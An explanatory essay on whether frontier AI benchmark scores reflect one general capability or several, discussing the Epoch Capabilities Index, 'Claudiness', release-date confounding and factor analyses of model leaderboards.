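Developers rarely let outsiders test a frontier model before post-training, so nearly every score for a model such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 reflects both stages of training. The scores fit a single scale well. We would expect a dominant factor if pretraining compute and post-training both raised general ability, but also if they raised different abilities and developers improved both at the same time.

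### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number based on its scores across many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

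Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so the method uses models tested on several to work out how the benchmarks compare. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. Since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(0) is 0.50, the hard benchmark is 2 units more difficult. Model B has been tested only on the hard one and scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark and 3 units above the easy one. Its predicted score on the easy benchmark is σ(3), or 95%. The actual fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

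Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The data do not fix the scale's zero point or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses a different scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current fit and scores for 264 models.

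The formula can represent only one kind of improvement. If post-training made a model better at agentic work (carrying out long tasks with tools) but left its knowledge unchanged, its fitted capability would rise by an intermediate amount. The model would score higher than predicted on agentic benchmarks and lower than predicted on knowledge tests. Evidence of a second dimension can therefore appear only in the prediction errors.

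Some of those errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different abilities. Overall, the predictions were fairly accurate, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

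The index can also rise without more pretraining compute. On the original scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. Within three Llama families, capability rose by 0.12 to 0.20 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At those rates, going from GPT-4.5's capability to GPT-5's would take roughly 16 to 106 times as much compute, but OpenAI probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also found that the highest ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

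Post-training probably explains much of these gains, along with the extra computation reasoning models use when answering. But a single index can't show whether the gains moved models in the same direction as pretraining compute does.

### "Claudiness"

To look for other dimensions, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the data behind the index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. PC1 explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive and fairly similar. PC2 contrasted two groups of benchmarks:

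| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | understanding video | −0.35 |

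The five models with the highest PC2 scores were all versions of Claude, hence the nickname "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. A model with a high score is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than expected for its general level.

Epoch AI then used parallel analysis, which compares the components with those found in random data of the same shape. PC1 was much larger than chance would produce, PC2 was borderline, and the rest were consistent with noise. The borderline result is harder to judge because Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the five most similar models, which can make similar models look even more alike and so strengthen a pattern like PC2. A fair comparison would need random data with the same gaps, filled in the same way.

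Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is making Claude this way on purpose, because the pattern fits the company's focus on agentic coding. Anthropic could do much of this in post-training, where a model can practise using tools and receive rewards for completing tasks. But a developer also chooses the pretraining data and how the model handles images, and either choice could explain weak vision scores. The amount of post-training can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 are both among the lowest five but only GPT-5 is a reasoning model.

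Testing the base models would help settle this. If Claudiness comes from post-training, Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models should score about the same on PC2 and diverge only after post-training. If it comes from pretraining, the base models should already differ. Outside researchers could run a weaker test by giving an open base model agentic training and checking whether its scores on computer use rise much more than its scores on vision and mathematics. A positive result would show that post-training can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Claude.

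Epoch AI also describes two possible explanations for a large PC1. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one. In that world, post-training could improve one ability without the others while a single factor still dominated the rankings.

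### Instruction following on the general factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found one factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models from the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Parallel analysis did not support a second factor. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA.

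One of the ten benchmarks, IFBench, tests whether models follow explicit constraints, as IFEval does. Its loading was 0.86, close to those of AIME 2025 (0.87) and the agentic test Terminal-Bench (0.83). Instruction following therefore looks like part of general ability here, whereas much of the variation in IFEval on the Open LLM Leaderboard was separate from general ability.

The difference may come from the choice of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard includes many base models and fine-tunes of widely varying quality, and they differ sharply on IFEval. Frontier developers all train their models to follow instructions, so this contrast is largely missing among them. The remaining differences may mostly reflect which developers have better models overall. Also, as in Ai2's analysis, a single test of instruction following couldn't form its own factor. A loading of 0.86 leaves 26% of the variance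 in IFBench unexplained, and some of that could reflect a separate ability.

The same paper includes a test similar to one Epoch AI proposed for telling a deep world from a contingent one, which checks whether an unusual benchmark still correlates with general capability. Ten models took Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test that involves completing patterns of shapes. Their scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with their averages on standard benchmarks. With ten models, however, the true correlation could be nearly 0.7, and the low figure may reflect trouble reading images instead of a separate reasoning ability. When averaged with scores from the paper's two other tests, the results correlated at 0.86 with the standard benchmarks.

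### How release dates can create a single factor

Later models tend to have both more compute and better post-training. Across the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared, the median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.68 for pairs from different fields, and 0.79 for pairs from the same field. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more easily from those of other benchmarks.

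A constructed dataset shows how far this can go. Models come out on four dates, t = 0 to 3. A knowledge test depends only on pretraining compute and a constraints test only on post-training:

knowledge = 30 + 10t ± 5

constraints = 30 + 10t ± 5

A plus sign in the first line means that the developer used more compute than was usual at the time, and a plus sign in the second means the same for post-training. In one version of the data, the two signs are independent. In the other, richer developers tend to do more of both, so the signs match for three-quarters of the models. PCA on the standardised scores gives:

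| | Correlation between tests | Variance on PC1 | Correlation after removing the time trend | Variance on PC1 after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signs | 0.83 | 92% | 0 | 50% |
| Signs usually match | 0.92 | 96% | 0.50 | 75% |

Compute never affects the constraints test and post-training never affects the knowledge test, yet the first principal component (PC1) explains more than 90% of the variance and weights the two tests equally. An analyst could easily mistake PC1 for a general ability that both kinds of training raise.

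If the signs are independent, removing the time trend exposes the mistake, because PC1's share falls to 50%, the lowest possible with two tests. If the signs usually match, a fairly strong factor remains, even though it reflects only the developers' resources. The correction would also remove any real gain in general ability that better post-training produced year after year.

### Removing the time trend from real scores

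Krakauer made this correction for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Removing its effect lowered PC1's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all the benchmarks were still positively correlated. So even among models released at about the same time, those that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on the others. This pattern could come from differences in developers' funding, as in the second version of the constructed data, or from a real general ability.

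Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. The fall in PC1's share from 92% to 64% on four benchmarks is part of a longer series:

| Period | Models | Variance on PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure covers the period most relevant to post-training, because it begins with the first reasoning models, which Krakauer suggests introduced a second dimension. But the figure is based on only four models, which can produce at most three components, so even random scores would put at least a third of the variance on PC1, and usually much more. Parallel analysis didn't support a second factor in any period with enough models to test.

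The fall between the two middle periods is based on slightly more data. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, PC1's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain this because scores hardly change within a six-month period. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, and MATH scores rose by about 34 points a year across the sample. Differences in release date therefore probably account for some of the 92%, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

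*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a larger and newer sample of 96 Artificial Analysis entries that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in July 2026. Some entries were the same model at different reasoning settings. The first principal component explained 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported only one factor before and after correcting for release date.

To measure the effect of the correction, Zhu extracted three factors and calculated how much of their shared variance belonged to the first. This share fell 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. With one entry per released model, the drop was 24.1 points. Release date explained about half the variance in the first factor's scores, but the sample is too small to show how much of the factor would remain without it.

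Zhu's first factor may not be a good measure of general ability. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional or agentic work, and Zhu predicted the scores on each from the other 11. The first factor explained only 11% of the variance, compared with 77% for a simple average of the other benchmarks. A general factor should have done about as well as the average. All three factors explained 81%, so one number doesn't capture all of the structure. However, this advantage disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

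### Four abilities instead of one

A 2026 Bayesian extension of the ECI replaces the single capability with four. Every benchmark loads positively on each capability, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The four fitted dimensions correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The model predicted held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version did.

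These axes depend heavily on assumptions, because scores fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks. Repeated runs found different axes until the analysts added two assumptions. The first ranked groups of human test-takers by expertise. The second was that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last, by more if more time passed between them. This second assumption builds release date into the estimates, so the fit can't show whether compute and post-training improved separately over time.

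None of the axes represents instruction following or format compliance. The agentic axis is the most likely to reflect post-training, but the fit does not model the stage of training at which an ability arose. Claudiness would appear as high agentic ability with lower values on the other axes, but the fit would not explain where that pattern came from.

### Data that could separate compute from post-training

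In the constructed dataset, adding one pair of models would be enough to reveal the two dimensions. If the two shared a base model and differed only in post-training, the one with more post-training would have a higher constraints score and the same knowledge score. If they were base models that differed only in compute, the one with more compute would have a higher knowledge score and the same constraints score. Adding any number of released models would not help as long as compute and post-training kept rising together.

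The most useful data on frontier models would be scores for base checkpoints (copies of the model saved before post-training) on the same benchmarks as the released versions. Developers could publish these scores without releasing the checkpoints. They would need to include worked examples in the prompts, or use scoring that doesn't depend on written answers, so that base models don't lose points for answer format.

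Comparing several post-trained versions of one base model would avoid most of that problem. For example, DeepSeek made V3 and R1 from the same base model, and both are in Krakauer's sample. The difference between their benchmark scores reflects post-training and R1's longer reasoning when answering. Comparing different reasoning settings of a single released model, like those in Zhu's data, can't show the effect of post-training because the settings share all their training.

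Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers a way to compare such versions field by field. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only benchmarks from one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. Researchers could compare the gains between versions in each field with the gains between a smaller and a larger base model from the same family.
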